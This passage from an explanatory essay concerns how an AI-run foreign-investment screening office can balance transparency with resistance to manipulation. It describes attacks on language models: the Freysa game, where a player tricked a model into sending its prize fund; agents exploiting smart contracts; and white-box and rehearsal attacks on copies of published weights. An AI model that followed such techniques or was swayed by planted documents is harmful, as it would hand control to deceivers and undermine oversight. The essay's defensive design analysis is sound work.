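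The government introduced a new questionnaire and a secret formula in 2003, but a 2008 study cited by Camacho and Conover found individuals manipulating the second census too. Karisma, a Colombian digital rights group, reports that for a later version the planning agency changed the formula again and began checking people's answers against 34 public and private databases. These checks make lying harder even for someone who knows the formula.

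### Reasons and logs

Published reasons show a refused buyer what to challenge on appeal and help journalists notice when the office treats similar buyers differently. They also show a front company what to change. If the office refuses a sale because a state bank lent the purchase money, the next front company will borrow somewhere else.

Withholding reasons offers limited protection, because each approval or refusal still reveals something about the rule. Suppose the office has a secret limit on how much of a buyer foreigners may own. A state with several companies that would pass every other check could apply with one at 50% foreign ownership, then with another at 25% if refused or 75% if approved, and keep halving the range. Seven applications would locate the limit to within one percentage point, since 100 ÷ 2⁷ is about 0.8. If the office published reasons that stated the limit, one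 application would be enough.

Setting up seven companies takes time and money, and the search becomes much harder if the office weighs many facts together. But the state can also study the decisions on other people's applications, which takes almost no time or money.

A log records what the AI did in each case, including which registers it searched, which articles it opened, what it concluded from them and whether an official overruled it. Logs let outsiders check that the office did the work its published reasons describe. They can also expose corruption inside the office. Camacho and Conover could detect the cheating in Colombia because they had the answers behind each score as well as the formula, and could look for patterns across the whole country.

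An attacker may find an office's logs more useful than the reasons it gives for its decisions. If the logs show that the office always consults the same three trade newspapers, the attacker knows where to plant a flattering story about the buyer. If they show that officials spend two minutes on files under a certain value, the attacker can split the purchase into smaller ones. A forger can learn what to improve from an entry showing that the office caught a forged certificate. Logs also contain honest bidders' trade secrets, so the office could hardly publish them in full even if no foreign state were interested.

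### Code and instructions

Outside programmers who can read the office's software may find mistakes that its own staff missed, such as a register search that fails without warning on names in Cyrillic script. If the system prompt is also public, anyone can compare it with the law and check whether a minister has added an instruction that favours a friend. But an attacker can look for the same mistakes to exploit them, and can learn from the prompt exactly which instructions the attacker's own documents have to get around.

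The DAO, an investment fund launched in 2016, shows how an attacker can exploit public code. The fund was a *smart contract*, a program that runs on a blockchain and can hold and pay out money without anyone's approval. Investors put in about $150 million worth of ether, a cryptocurrency, and voted on how to invest it. Anybody could read the code, and several researchers publicly warned about weaknesses. In June 2016 an attacker found that the program paid out money before recording the payment, which made it possible to collect the same payment repeatedly. The attacker diverted about 3.6 million ether, worth over $50 million at the time.

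The fund's rules locked up the diverted money for several weeks. Before the lock expired, most of the people running the Ethereum blockchain adopted new software that in effect cancelled the theft, while a minority refused and kept the old ledger going as Ethereum Classic. People had spotted problems in the public code, but nobody fixed this one in time. The same kind of mistake still causes losses. It was behind 9% of the 541 attacks on smart contracts from 2020 to 2026 that Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected in *CyberChainBench*.

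A public office is mostly better placed than The DAO was to deal with an attack. It can pause its software, correct a mistake the same day and ask a court to cancel a permit, whereas The DAO's investors needed thousands of strangers to agree on a rescue. But the DAO theft was obvious as soon as the money moved, while it could take years for anyone to notice that a port sale had been wrongly approved, and the hostile state would have the use of the port in the meantime.

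Freysa, a game from November 2024, is closer to an attack on an AI-run office because the target was a language model. The model controlled a prize fund and had public instructions never to give the money away. Players paid a rising fee for each message, and most of the fees went into the fund. Everyone could read the earlier attempts. After 481 messages failed, a player got the model to treat its function for paying out money as one for receiving it, and the model transferred the whole fund, about $47,000.

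It is hard to say how much the public instructions helped, because nobody ran the same game with secret ones. Players also learned from watching one another fail, much as an attacker could learn from an office's published logs. The organisers had invited these attacks, and a failed message cost only the fee. But a spy who tried hundreds of messages on the screening office would attract attention long before finishing. The game also let one model make the transfer alone, whereas a sensibly built office wouldn't let one model grant a port permit alone.

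### AI agents that search public code

Until recently, public code was partly safe because reading it took skilled people a long time. AI agents are now taking over some of that work. Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project with Anthropic, gave ten models 405 smart contracts that thieves had attacked between 2020 and 2025. Working on simulated copies of the blockchain, with eight attempts per contract, the models between them produced working attacks on 207, or about half.

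A model's training data could have described some of these thefts, so Xiao and colleagues looked separately at thefts that happened after each model's training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, the best performer, still succeeded on 13 of 20.

The researchers also ran GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 2,849 recent smart contracts with no known flaws. Each model found two new flaws, together worth $3,694. Checking all the contracts once with GPT-5 cost $3,476, or about $1.22 per contract. A thief would barely have made a profit, but a state looking for a way into a government office wouldn't need to make one.

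The researchers couldn't reach the developers of either flawed contract. Four days after the agents found one of the flaws, a real attacker independently used it to take about $1,000. A public office at least has an address and staff who can respond to a warning, but they might have only a few days to do it.

Later results are more mixed. Peng and Wu (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, reexamined a benchmark from OpenAI and two partners in which agents had exploited 72.2% of a selected set of flaws. When they ran agents on real incidents, the agents detected up to 65% of the flaws but didn't complete an attack in any of 110 agent-incident pairings. The models' rankings also changed a good deal with the set-up.

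In tests published in June 2026, by contrast, Huang, Jiang and colleagues found that agents could complete many attacks. The best agent, built on GPT-5.5, scored 43.7% on attacking contracts, 37.5% on detecting flaws and 23.4% on repairing them, at about $2.39 per attack. The attack test told agents which function was faulty and what kind of flaw it had, so that score doesn't show how well they would do without this information. Together, the studies show that agents can exploit some flaws in public code cheaply, but not how often they would succeed against an unfamiliar system. Developers have since released stronger models.

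The low score for repairs is bad for defenders, although many contracts are unusually difficult to repair because nobody can change them after launch. After thieves stole more than $26 million from the Truebit platform in January 2026, the company urged people to avoid the affected contract, according to The Record's *At least $26 million in crypto stolen from Truebit platform* (2026). An office can have its own agents search its code for flaws before publication, fix what they find and search again whenever a better model comes out.

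Smart contracts are also unusually hard to hide. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2025) note in *Insecurity Through Obscurity* that most blockchains expose the machine-readable version of every program. Withholding the human-readable version therefore hides only part of the program. An office that runs its software on its own servers can hide much more, at least until someone breaks in or leaks a copy.

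A developer can also publish code in a form that slows down automated searches. In *When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input*, Huang, Ji and colleagues (2026) kept the readable code public but split contracts across several blockchain addresses, so that an agent first had to work out which code actually ran. In tests on 387 flawed contracts, agents correctly identified the flaw 6.6% of the time, down from 23.5%. But independent researchers who want to report flaws have to do the same extra work, and a state could assign people to do it once for a target it cared about.

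### Weights, and rehearsal on a private copy

If the office publishes its model's weights, universities, newspapers and opposition parties can test the model without asking permission. They can look for bias against buyers from particular countries, search for backdoors by examining the model's internal activity, and rerun old cases. This independent testing is especially valuable if people suspect that the government's own auditors are too friendly.

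Publishing the model also gives a hostile state its own copy. Each attempt against the real office needs a company and an application, and a clumsy attempt may start an investigation. But the state can try thousands of versions of the same application on its copy without anyone seeing the failures. Huang, Ji and colleagues make the same point about smart contracts, where an attacker can test an attack locally and automatically discard it if it fails.

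Suppose a misleading application has a 0.5% chance of fooling the model. A state that submits one to the real office will almost certainly fail. But if it tries 1,000 different versions on a private copy of the model, and each has the same independent chance, the probability that at least one works is about 99% (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰). The state can then run the successful version many times to see whether it works reliably, and submit only that one, so the office receives a single application.

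An attacker with full access to a model's weights can also mount a *white-box attack*. They can calculate how small changes to a document's text would affect the model's answer, using much the same mathematics as developers use in training. An attacker who can only send the model questions has to guess which changes might sway it. Calculating makes it faster to find a version that works, and it may turn up odd wordings that a person would never think of trying.

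An attacker's rehearsal is more useful the more closely the copy matches the real office. With the weights alone, the attacker can test how the model reads text, but the real office also has a system prompt, tools and rules in ordinary software. If the office publishes those too, the attacker can rebuild nearly all of it and test a complete port application on the copy. The risk of publishing both the code and the weights is therefore greater than the sum of the separate risks.

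Keeping the weights secret makes all of this harder, but an attacker may be able to practise on a similar model. If the office uses a commercial model, the state can rent it. The supplier might notice thousands of strange port applications and close the account, but the state could spread them over many accounts. If the office has fine-tuned a downloadable model, the state can download the original, and attacks that work on it may also work on the office's version. The state could also train an imitation on the office's published decisions and reasons.

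Attacks can also carry over between models with no such connection. In the prompt-injection competition described earlier, attacks carried over from the most resistant model to weaker ones, but not from one of the weaker models to the most resistant. Secrecy therefore protects an office more when its model is more resistant than any the attacker can practise on, which is hard to guarantee against a state with good AI laboratories of its own. Secrecy also depends on nobody stealing the weights.

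The office can rewrite a leaked system prompt in an afternoon and change a rule within months, but it can't take back published weights from people who have downloaded them. To make those copies useless for practicing attacks, the office has to replace the model with one that doesn't have the same weaknesses, and retraining the old model slightly may not be enough.

Even a perfect copy of the office's software doesn't include the people and institutions the office consults. The front company can use a copy to test how the model will read its ownership certificate, but it has to submit the certificate without knowing what a foreign register will reply when the office asks about it, or what a former employee will tell a suspicious investigator.

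## How can it account for its decisions without making them easy to game?

Anything the screening office publishes about its reasons helps honest buyers appeal, but it also helps front companies try again. The office therefore has to decide what to disclose, to whom and when.

The case for secrecy is that attackers who don't know a rule have to find it by trial and error, and each failed attempt can arouse suspicion. Businesses often rely on this. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users* that the American credit-scoring company Fair Isaac keeps its exact formula secret to make gaming harder, and that Google keeps changing its secret search ranking algorithm for the same purpose.

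One argument for openness is that secret rules can be discovered. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) recounts a news report about a swindler who spent several months studying how a phone-based lender approved loans. He used 30 SIM cards to generate data, worked out the algorithm, took $30,000 in one day and vanished. A foreign service could probe a public office in the same way, using companies instead of SIM cards. Openness also lets outsiders find flaws before an attacker exploits them. And even if secrecy worked perfectly, people subject to an office's power would still be owed reasons, because without them they can't tell a lawful refusal from a mistaken or corrupt one.

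Secrecy may also fail to keep a rule from a foreign service that has recruited one official. Honest buyers, journalists and most members of parliament still wouldn't know the rule, so secrecy would mainly hinder the people who might have noticed the corruption.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the Dutch-born linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns everything about it except the key. He reasoned that an army can change a key overnight but can't quickly replace a whole cipher system after the enemy captures it. Modern encryption follows this rule, known as *Kerckhoffs's principle*. For example, the methods that protect bank payments are public, and researchers have spent decades trying to break them.

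Kerckhoffs argued that nobody should rely on the secrecy of something that is hard to replace. He did not call for publishing everything, though people sometimes read the principle that way. Applying it to the screening office means asking what could serve as the key.

A good key is easy to change, and an almost correct guess at it doesn't help an attacker. The model's weights are slow to replace, and an attack developed on a similar model may still work on them. The system prompt is easy to change, but a rough guess at it is good enough for an attacker, because a convincing false document doesn't depend on the prompt's exact wording. A secret limit on foreign ownership is also a poor key, because an attacker can discover it by submitting a handful of applications.

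So nothing inside a learned model works much like a key, but two things outside it do. One is the secret key that a ministry or company register uses to sign its documents. The other is a random choice the office makes after an application arrives, such as which of the buyer's claims to investigate in depth. Nobody can steal that choice beforehand because it hasn't been made yet, and knowing the last choice doesn't help predict the next.

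The office could also try to do without a key by using a rule that is too hard to game even when everyone knows it. Björkegren and colleagues tested this idea on real people.

### An experiment with 1,557 phone users in Kenya

Some Kenyan lenders decide on small loans by analysing how applicants use their phones. Björkegren and colleagues worked with the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi, to build an app that imitated such a lender, and 1,557 people took part. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making real loans, so the app paid people according to what it predicted about them, such as whether they had a high income. The researchers already had each person's answers to a survey and an intelligence test, and the app's records of how they used their phones when they weren't being rewarded for it, so they could measure how far each payment was from the correct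 amount.

They first needed to know how hard each behaviour was to fake. In some weeks they offered no reward, which showed how each person normally used their phone. In other weeks they picked one behaviour at random and paid people for it, for example 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. If a small reward changes a behaviour a lot, that behaviour is easy to fake.

To turn the responses into costs, they assumed that the cost of faking rises with the square of the change. Making *d* extra calls costs a person ½*cd*², where *c* is larger for behaviours that are harder to fake. If each call earns a reward *b*, the person's profit is *bd* − ½*cd*², which is highest when *d* = *b*/*c*. The researchers estimated *c* at about 0.035 for sending a text and 0.48 for making a call. At one cent per action, that implies about 29 extra texts a week but only two extra calls.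 For receiving a call, *c* was higher still, at 1.11, presumably because somebody else has to make it. Faking was also twice as easy for someone at the 90th percentile of skill as for someone at the 10th.

Next they built two kinds of decision rule, each using at most three behaviours. The standard kind used the weights that best predicted the right payment if people carried on as normal. In simplified form, with one behaviour, it minimised the average of (*y* − *a* − *bx*)², where *y* is the right payment, *x* is the person's normal behaviour, and *a* and *b* are the numbers that define the rule. The robust kind minimised the average of (*y* − *a* − *b*(*x* + *b*/*c*))². The added *b*/*c* is the amount of faking that the rule would cause, so the robust method takes into account how people would respond to each possible rule.

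Faking distorts the scores because some people are better at it than others, so a poor person who is good at faking can look like a rich person who isn't. If everybody faked by the same amount, the researchers could subtract it from every score. To limit this distortion, the robust method tends to give less weight to behaviours that are easy to fake. In the rule for predicting income, the weight on outgoing texts shrank by almost three quarters, while the weight on outgoing calls fell by only 13%. The rule also replaced incoming texts with evening texts, which were somewhat harder to fake.

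Finally, the app offered people up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if it classified them as, say, high earners. Some people saw only this offer. Others also saw the exact formula and a calculator that showed how much different behaviour would earn. This table gives the typical error in the payments (the root mean squared error) across all the characteristics tested.

| Rule | Formula secret | Formula disclosed |
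|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosure made the standard rule's error 23% larger, while the robust rule did about 11% worse when disclosed than when secret. An organisation that switched from a secret standard rule to a disclosed robust one would see its error grow by only 9.3%. Björkegren and colleagues put the same increase at about 8% in the 2020 version of the paper, but the change hardly matters because the margin of error on the newer figure runs from roughly 1% to 18%.

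The experiment also provides some evidence for secrecy. When people weren't shown the formula, they often guessed wrong, and 61% of the measured changes in behaviour went in the direction the rule penalised. When they were shown it, 75% went in the direction it rewarded, although most of the individual changes were too small to rule out chance. But each challenge lasted only about a week, and the swindler with the SIM cards had much longer.

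The exact percentages shouldn't be taken as a general estimate of how much accuracy is lost through transparency. Phone use explained only about 3% of the differences in income, so the payments were inaccurate before anyone cheated, and a rule that started out accurate could lose proportionally more. The percentages may also be too high for a typical rule. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) explain in the August 2026 online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* that they favoured characteristics for which the two kinds of rule differed enough to compare, which tends to select rules that are unusually sensitive to manipulation. The robust rule's advantage under disclosure could easily have been chance for income alone, but it is better supported across all the characteristics (*p* = 0.021).

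### Why a state's costs are different

The Kenyan participants were competing for about $10. Across the small range of rewards tested, their behaviour changed roughly in proportion to the reward, but nobody knows whether this holds when the prize is a port. A state may spend a lot once to set up a convincing company, and then very little on each further fake.

The robust method is also designed to keep the average error small. If one buyer in 500 is a front company, a rule can be badly wrong about that buyer and still have an excellent average. That suited Björkegren and colleagues, who were trying to predict a whole population well, but a screening office most needs to be right about the rare front company.

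The researchers could also check which answers were right, but the office may wait years to learn whether a buyer was working for a foreign state, or never find out. It can't run the cost experiment either, because hostile intelligence services won't take part.

It could ask experts instead. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, including researchers and online workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond to the rewards. The guesses were mostly too low and only loosely matched the measured costs (a correlation of 0.30). Even so, rules built on the guesses did much better in simulations than the standard rule for one of the two characteristics tested, and about the same for the other. A screening office could put similar questions to former intelligence officers and company registrars, and hire a red team to find out what a false trading history costs. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023),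 in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, show how to make predictions manipulation-proof when the cost of manipulation is known, but the office would have only rough estimates of that cost for a state.

Rough estimates may still be enough to rank the evidence. A state has plenty of money and can issue real documents, so a long trading history, a respected auditor and a certificate from the state's own company register are all weak evidence. Handing the port's computers and cranes to an independent domestic operator is stronger evidence, because it removes much of the control that a hostile state would be buying the port to get.

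The office would also have to stick to its ranking. Frankel and Kartik argue in *Improving Information* that a decision-maker who can commit to a rule in advance does better by "flattening" it, which means giving manipulable data less weight than would seem best afterwards. Once the flattened rule is working, people fake less and the data look more trustworthy, so the office's analysts will be tempted to increase the weight, which would make faking worthwhile again. Repeated retraining can have the same problem. In simulations by Björkegren and colleagues, a standard rule retrained on each round of manipulated data came close to the robust rule after about four rounds, and then got worse.

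### When publishing a rule helps the office

Disclosure can also help under some conditions, although this section has so far treated it as a harm to limit. Applicants who know the rule may improve what the decision-maker cares about.

Wang and colleagues show this with a mathematical model of hiring. A firm wants to hire talented applicants and can observe two traits. One, such as education, makes people more productive, and talented people acquire it more easily. The other is only correlated with talent, and anyone can copy it with almost no effort.

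While the firm keeps the rule secret, applicants know that it uses a second signal, but they can't copy the signal because they don't know what it is. The signal helps talented applicants stand out, so they put less effort into education. Once the firm publishes the rule, everyone copies the second signal, which becomes worthless, and talented applicants have to stand out through education. If education takes them much less effort than it takes others, only they acquire enough of it, and the firm can tell the two groups apart. If it takes them only slightly less effort, both groups study more and the firm can't tell them apart, but it still gains if education raises productivity enough.

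The applicants are often worse off, because they pay for the extra education. The result also depends on the firm having a signal that improves performance. If every signal is superficial, the firm only loses information by publishing the rule.

In the port case, an independent operator plays the role of education, and a well-designed website is the signal that anyone can copy. The theory seems to support requiring an independent operator, since an honest investor loses much less by giving up control than a hostile state does. The office loses little by publishing this requirement, and buyers can prepare for it. But someone has to check that the operator really is independent.

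*Causal Strategic Linear Regression* (Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod, 2020) uses the example of car insurance. If an insurer gives a discount for taking a driving course, people will take it to get the discount. If the course makes them safer drivers, the insurer also has fewer accidents to pay for. To discover which behaviours have such effects, the paper proposes that a decision-maker publish a series of different rules, observe how people respond to each, and record what happens afterwards.

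Their proofs assume that outcomes depend linearly on people's features, that the burden of effort rises with its square, and that the decision-maker sees the outcome in every round. An insurer sees accidents within a year or so, but the screening office would see almost nothing for a decade, and it can't approve a few risky port sales to find out which conditions work. It would have to base its conditions on engineering and experience of past sabotage. Shavit and colleagues also show that the rule that improves behaviour most may not be the one that predicts best, so an office that judged its rule only by predictive accuracy could discard a useful safety condition.

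### American tax audits: public law, secret selection

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has faced this problem for decades. Tax law is public, so people know what they owe and which deductions they may claim. The IRS can't examine every return closely, so its computers score individual returns by how likely an audit is to change the tax due. But the IRS keeps the scoring formula secret. Congress lets it withhold its standards for selecting returns when publishing them would seriously impair tax enforcement.

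The IRS uses the secret score to choose whom to examine, not to decide how much they owe. An auditor then has to apply the public law to evidence, and the taxpayer can answer, appeal and go to court. The IRS also audits a random sample of returns, partly to keep the scoring formula up to date, because otherwise it would learn only about the kinds of cheating it already looked for.

Secret selection can still do harm, because an audit is a burden even for someone who owes nothing. In 2023 a team of academic and Treasury economists used confidential tax records to estimate that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at about three to five times the rate of other taxpayers. The IRS doesn't record race, so the team inferred it from names and addresses. The commissioner later said the agency's initial findings also suggested a disparity. Taxpayers couldn't have discovered it themselves, since each saw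 only their own audit. The researchers found it because they had access to the records, and they could report it without publishing the IRS's formula for choosing whom to audit.

A screening office could likewise separate how it selects cases to investigate from how it decides them. A secret check might flag a loan that resembles those used by earlier front companies. The flag would start an investigation, but the office could refuse the sale only on grounds stated in its public rules. Otherwise, buyers would be subject to rules they could not see.

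The comparison is limited because the IRS receives well over a hundred million individual returns a year, while few countries sell more than a handful of ports. The screening office can investigate every large purchase, so it has less need for a secret method of choosing among them.

### What the law requires it to explain

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic" of certain automated decisions about them, as Björkegren and colleagues note. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice explained what this means in the case of an Austrian customer whom a phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court ruled that the customer must be able to understand which personal data the system used and how, so handing over a complicated formula isn't enough. If the company claims that part of the answer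 is a trade secret, it must show that part to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

This ruling makes the conflict smaller than it first appears, because a useful explanation can reveal much less than the full formula. However, the regulation protects people, not companies, and allows exceptions for national security, so a port buyer would often need to rely on other law.

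In a closer American case, President Obama ordered Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese citizens, in 2012 to sell four wind-farm projects it had bought in Oregon near a Navy training site. A federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that the government had to show Ralls the unclassified evidence behind the decision and let it respond, but could keep the classified evidence secret. So even in national-security screening, a court may require more than an unexplained refusal.

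In the port case, the office could tell the buyer that it had failed to show who was financing the purchase, and that a named bank had denied making the loan described in the file. The buyer can respond to both points without knowing which pattern in the accounts made the office call the bank.

A language model can also give a fluent explanation that had little to do with how it reached its decision. The office should therefore require the stated grounds to be enough to justify the decision under the public rules, with evidence attached for each ground. An appeal body can then check a refusal without knowing what happened inside the model.

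### Random checks, delays and vetted auditors

Random checks fit Kerckhoffs's principle best. The office publishes the procedure and keeps only the random draw secret, making it after the file is complete. Suppose a buyer's file contains 40 claims, five of them false, and investigators examine eight at random. They have about a 69% chance of picking at least one false claim. If only one claim is false, the chance falls to 20%. Random checks are therefore better at catching an elaborate cover story than a single well-placed lie, so the office should always check the few claims that matter most, such as who controls the buyer, and choose the others at random.

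Investigators also have to recognise false claims, and the threat of being caught may not deter a state. If a cheat gains *G* by succeeding and loses *L* if the office catches it, cheating is worthwhile unless the chance of being caught exceeds *G*/(*G* + *L*). For a commercial buyer with *G* = 100 and *L* = 300, that threshold is 25%. For a state that stands to gain the same amount but loses only a disposable company worth 20, it is 83%. Investigators who recognise half of all false claims would catch only 50% even if they checked every one. Against a state, random checks therefore help by catching false claims rather than by deterring them.

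Randomising the decision itself would be a mistake. Shavit and colleagues cite theoretical work arguing that random classification rules can serve a decision-maker better than fixed ones. But Björkegren and colleagues object that randomising a rule undermines a main purpose of transparency, which is to let people know how they are evaluated. An honest buyer can also accept a random inspection much more easily than a random refusal.

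Delayed publication works when the information goes out of date. A log of how the office investigated a port sale is less useful to an attacker once the office has replaced the model and changed the checks. So the delay should end when the office retires a method, not simply after a fixed number of years. A hostile state can wait five years, and if the office still works the same way, the old log would still help it get past the checks. There should also be a final deadline, or officials could hide an embarrassing method for ever by never retiring it. The office should not delay giving its reasons for a refusal, because the buyer needs them before the time for an appeal runs out.

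Vetted auditors can see everything at once, including the weights, the fraud checks and the complete logs. They might come from the national audit office, a parliamentary committee and a few universities. The tax study shows what such people can find. (Cryptographic methods called zero-knowledge proofs may also let an office prove certain facts about a model without revealing it.)

A foreign service can recruit or hack any of the auditors. If 20 people have full access and each has a 1% chance per year of leaking the secrets (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak within five years is about 63%. The office can lower the risk by making auditors work on its own machines and by splitting access among them. It should still plan for a leak by making sure it can change its fraud checks quickly.

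The auditors also need the freedom to report bad news. If the minister chooses them and can veto what they publish, the public gains little from their access. It would be better if parliament or a court appointed them and they could publish any finding, leaving out only details that would help an attacker.

### A disclosure plan for the screening office

The plan below publishes everything that defines a buyer's rights. It restricts material that mainly helps someone rehearse an attack, but auditors can see all of it.

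| Item | Who sees it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria, thresholds and safety conditions | Everyone | Before they take effect |
| Types of evidence accepted, and how much each counts | Everyone | Before they take effect |
| Reasons for a refusal, with the evidence | The buyer; a version without trade secrets for everyone | With the decision; the public version soon after |
| Reasons for an approval | Everyone, without trade secrets | Soon after the decision |
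| Procedure for random checks | Everyone | Always |
| Claims drawn for checking in a case | Auditors; the buyer | At once; once the checks are finished |
| Methods of detecting fraud | Auditors | At once; public after retirement, with a final deadline |
| Full case logs | Auditors; the appeal body for the case concerned | At once; edited versions public after the methods retire |
| Code for signatures, permissions and permits | Everyone | After the office has searched it for flaws |
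| System prompt: instructions that apply the law | Everyone | Before use |
| System prompt: instructions for spotting fraud | Auditors | As for fraud methods |
| Model weights | Auditors, on controlled machines | Before use and at every change |
| Error rates, overrulings and results by buyer's country | Everyone | Every few months |
| Unrepaired weaknesses | Auditors and the engineers repairing them | At once; public after repair, with a final deadline |

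Approvals are on the list because a corrupted office would do most of its damage through them. A refused buyer has reason to complain, but when a front company is allowed to buy a port, neither it nor the seller will object. Publishing the reasons for approvals gives rival bidders and journalists a chance to object while a court can still cancel the sale.

The institution should publish the code for permits and signatures because, under Kerckhoffs's principle, its security should depend on keeping the signing keys secret. Deciding which parts of the system prompt to publish is harder. An instruction to treat loans from a certain bank with suspicion could be a way to detect fraud or an unpublished rule against that bank's customers. The auditors should decide which it is, and publish the instruction if it can change a decision without further evidence.

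The strongest objection to the plan is that withholding the weights prevents most independent testing, while a state may practise on a similar model anyway. But publishing the weights can't be undone. As a compromise, the office could let outside researchers submit test files to a copy of the system to look for bias against buyers from particular countries. Researchers would have to use their own names and would get a limited number of tries. A foreign service could gain access by posing as a researcher, but the office would have a record of everything it tried.

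If the office runs an unmodified model that anyone can download, keeping the weights secret is pointless. The office should then say which model it uses and assume that the front company has already tested its application on that model.

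## How can the institution be designed so that one deception does limited harm?

A front company that has practised on a copy of the model may eventually get a bad application approved, whatever the screening office publishes or withholds. The office therefore needs a design that limits the damage one wrong approval can do before someone reverses it.

Such a design has to cope with attacks like the February 2016 theft from Bangladesh's central bank. Hackers got into the bank's computers and sent 35 payment orders, worth about $951 million, to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which held its dollars. The orders came through the proper system with valid credentials, so they looked genuine. The New York bank carried out five of them, worth $101 million. It held back the other 30, partly because a word in them happened to match a name on a sanctions list. Another bank noticed a misspelling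 and stopped $20 million, but most of the remaining $81 million vanished through casinos in the Philippines. American prosecutors later charged a North Korean programmer.

The hackers sent the orders as the weekend began in Bangladesh. New York's weekend followed, and then a public holiday in the Philippines, so the banks lost days when they could have frozen the money. Luck limited the loss more than planning did. The screening office can limit the harm deliberately by restricting what the AI may approve and by delaying approvals, as long as people are at work during the delay.

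### Limits and waiting periods

The most damage an undetected flaw can do is roughly the number of approvals per month, times the damage from each, times the number of months until someone notices. If the AI may approve three purchases a month without a human investigation, and a flaw stays hidden for eight months, investigators have at most 24 approvals to re-examine. Finding the flaw in four months would help as much as halving the monthly limit, so the limit works best together with regular audits of past decisions.

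Counting total foreign holdings is safer than capping the size of each purchase, because a state can evade a cap by buying a port in small pieces through several companies. For example, once foreign buyers of any kind hold a fifth of the country's container capacity, every further sale could go to human investigators. The office wouldn't need to know who was behind each company. The drawback is that an honest investor who arrives late gets a slower procedure than an identical one who came early.

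An attacker could also use up the monthly allowance with junk applications. When the office reaches its limit, it should hold the remaining cases for human review. Approving them automatically would reward the attacker for flooding the office, and refusing them would let a hostile state shut out its rivals.

Waiting periods make sense for acts that are hard to undo. A request for more papers can go out at once, but a permit to buy a port could take effect sixty days after the office publishes its reasons, so that people can object before the sale. The Bangladesh case suggests counting only the days when reviewers are working. The seller bears the risk that the price will change during the wait, and a foreign bidder may have to offer more than a domestic one to compensate.

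### Appeals and reversal

Since a front company won't appeal against its own approval, the law should let rival bidders, port workers and the local council appeal against it. Some competitors will appeal merely to delay a sale, so the appeal body needs the power to dismiss weak appeals quickly. It also shouldn't rely on another copy of the office's model, which would probably make the same mistake.

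Winning an appeal doesn't always restore what the country had before. In 2016 the Chinese company Kunlun bought control of the dating app Grindr, and it sold the app in 2020 after the American committee that screens foreign investment objected. The sale couldn't have taken back any user data copied during those four years.

A port office could make a sale easier to reverse by approving it in stages. During the first year the buyer would own the shares, while the existing operator kept the passwords, the crane software and the shipping records. If the office discovered during that year that a hostile state had deceived it into approving the sale, a court could cancel the sale and the state would gain little. Many honest buyers would bid less because they would have to wait a year for control. A permit that the government could cancel at any time for any reason would put them off much more,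 so after the first year the law should allow cancellation only for fraud.

### Dividing the powers

An attacker who gains control of one part of the office shouldn't be able to complete a sale with that part alone. The ministry could set the criteria but have no power over individual cases. The AI would judge the cases, and a separate agency would run the software that issues permits. The engineers who update the model would have no access to the criteria. Each part would need its own administrators, because a single administrator with every password would have control over all of them.

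It should also be easier to stop a sale than to approve one. Approval could require every part of the office to agree, while any one part could pause the sale. But a hostile state that recruited one official could then hold up an ally's purchase, so a pause could lapse after two weeks unless a court confirms it. Changes to the criteria should face the strictest controls, because one loosened definition affects every later case. People outside the office should approve any change, and it should not apply to applications already in progress.

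In *Governing AI Agents with Democratic ‘Algorithmic Institutions’*, Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça (2026) argue for spreading authority over AI agents among several independent centres. They warn against simply adding layers of algorithmic controllers that end up excluding people. The paper is an opinion piece without measurements, but other researchers have measured how much more protection several models give than one.

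### Should several models vote?

A popular proposal is to have three models judge each file and go with the majority. Suppose each model wrongly approves 10% of front companies, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is wrong when exactly two models are wrong (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.027) or all three are (0.1³ = 0.001). The majority therefore approves 2.8% of front companies, less than a third of the rate for one model.

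Safeguards that share a weakness can all fail together, which engineers call a *common-cause failure*. Suppose three models decide each file by majority vote, each model fails on 10% of files, and 60% of those failures are common-cause. Then all three fail together on 6% of files, and on the rest each fails independently about 4% of the time. The majority fails with probability 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.0047, or about 0.064, so using three models instead of one removes only about a third of the errors.

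The office could instead approve only when all three models agree, and send every other file to a person. This table compares the rules, assuming the models also wrongly object to 10% of honest buyers in the same pattern.

| Approval needs | Front companies approved, independent errors | Front companies approved, 60% shared | Honest buyers held up, independent errors | Honest buyers held up, 60% shared |
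|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 6.4% | 2.8% | 6.4% |
| All three | 0.1% | 6.0% | 27% | 17% |

Requiring all three reviewers to approve a file would be an excellent rule if their errors were independent and the institution could tolerate the delays. When the reviewers share a weakness, this rule is hardly better than requiring a majority, because a file that exploits the weakness gets all three approvals.

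Real models share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard, where random choice would give 33%, and 42% on the other, where it would give 13%. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even if they came from different companies. (These figures measure agreement among pairs that have already failed, so they can't be put into the voting sum as the share of common failures.)

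Some of this agreement may arise because certain mistakes are easy for any model to make. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) corrected for this in a study of 38 models. They estimated how differently two models organise text by running a compression program on their answers, separately and together, and checked how often the pair made the same mistakes on ten unrelated sets of questions. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum possible agreement, the most similar pairs scored 0.167 and the most different pairs 0.086. Choosing models that write differently may remove about half of the excess agreement, though the study found a correlation and didn't build any voting panels.

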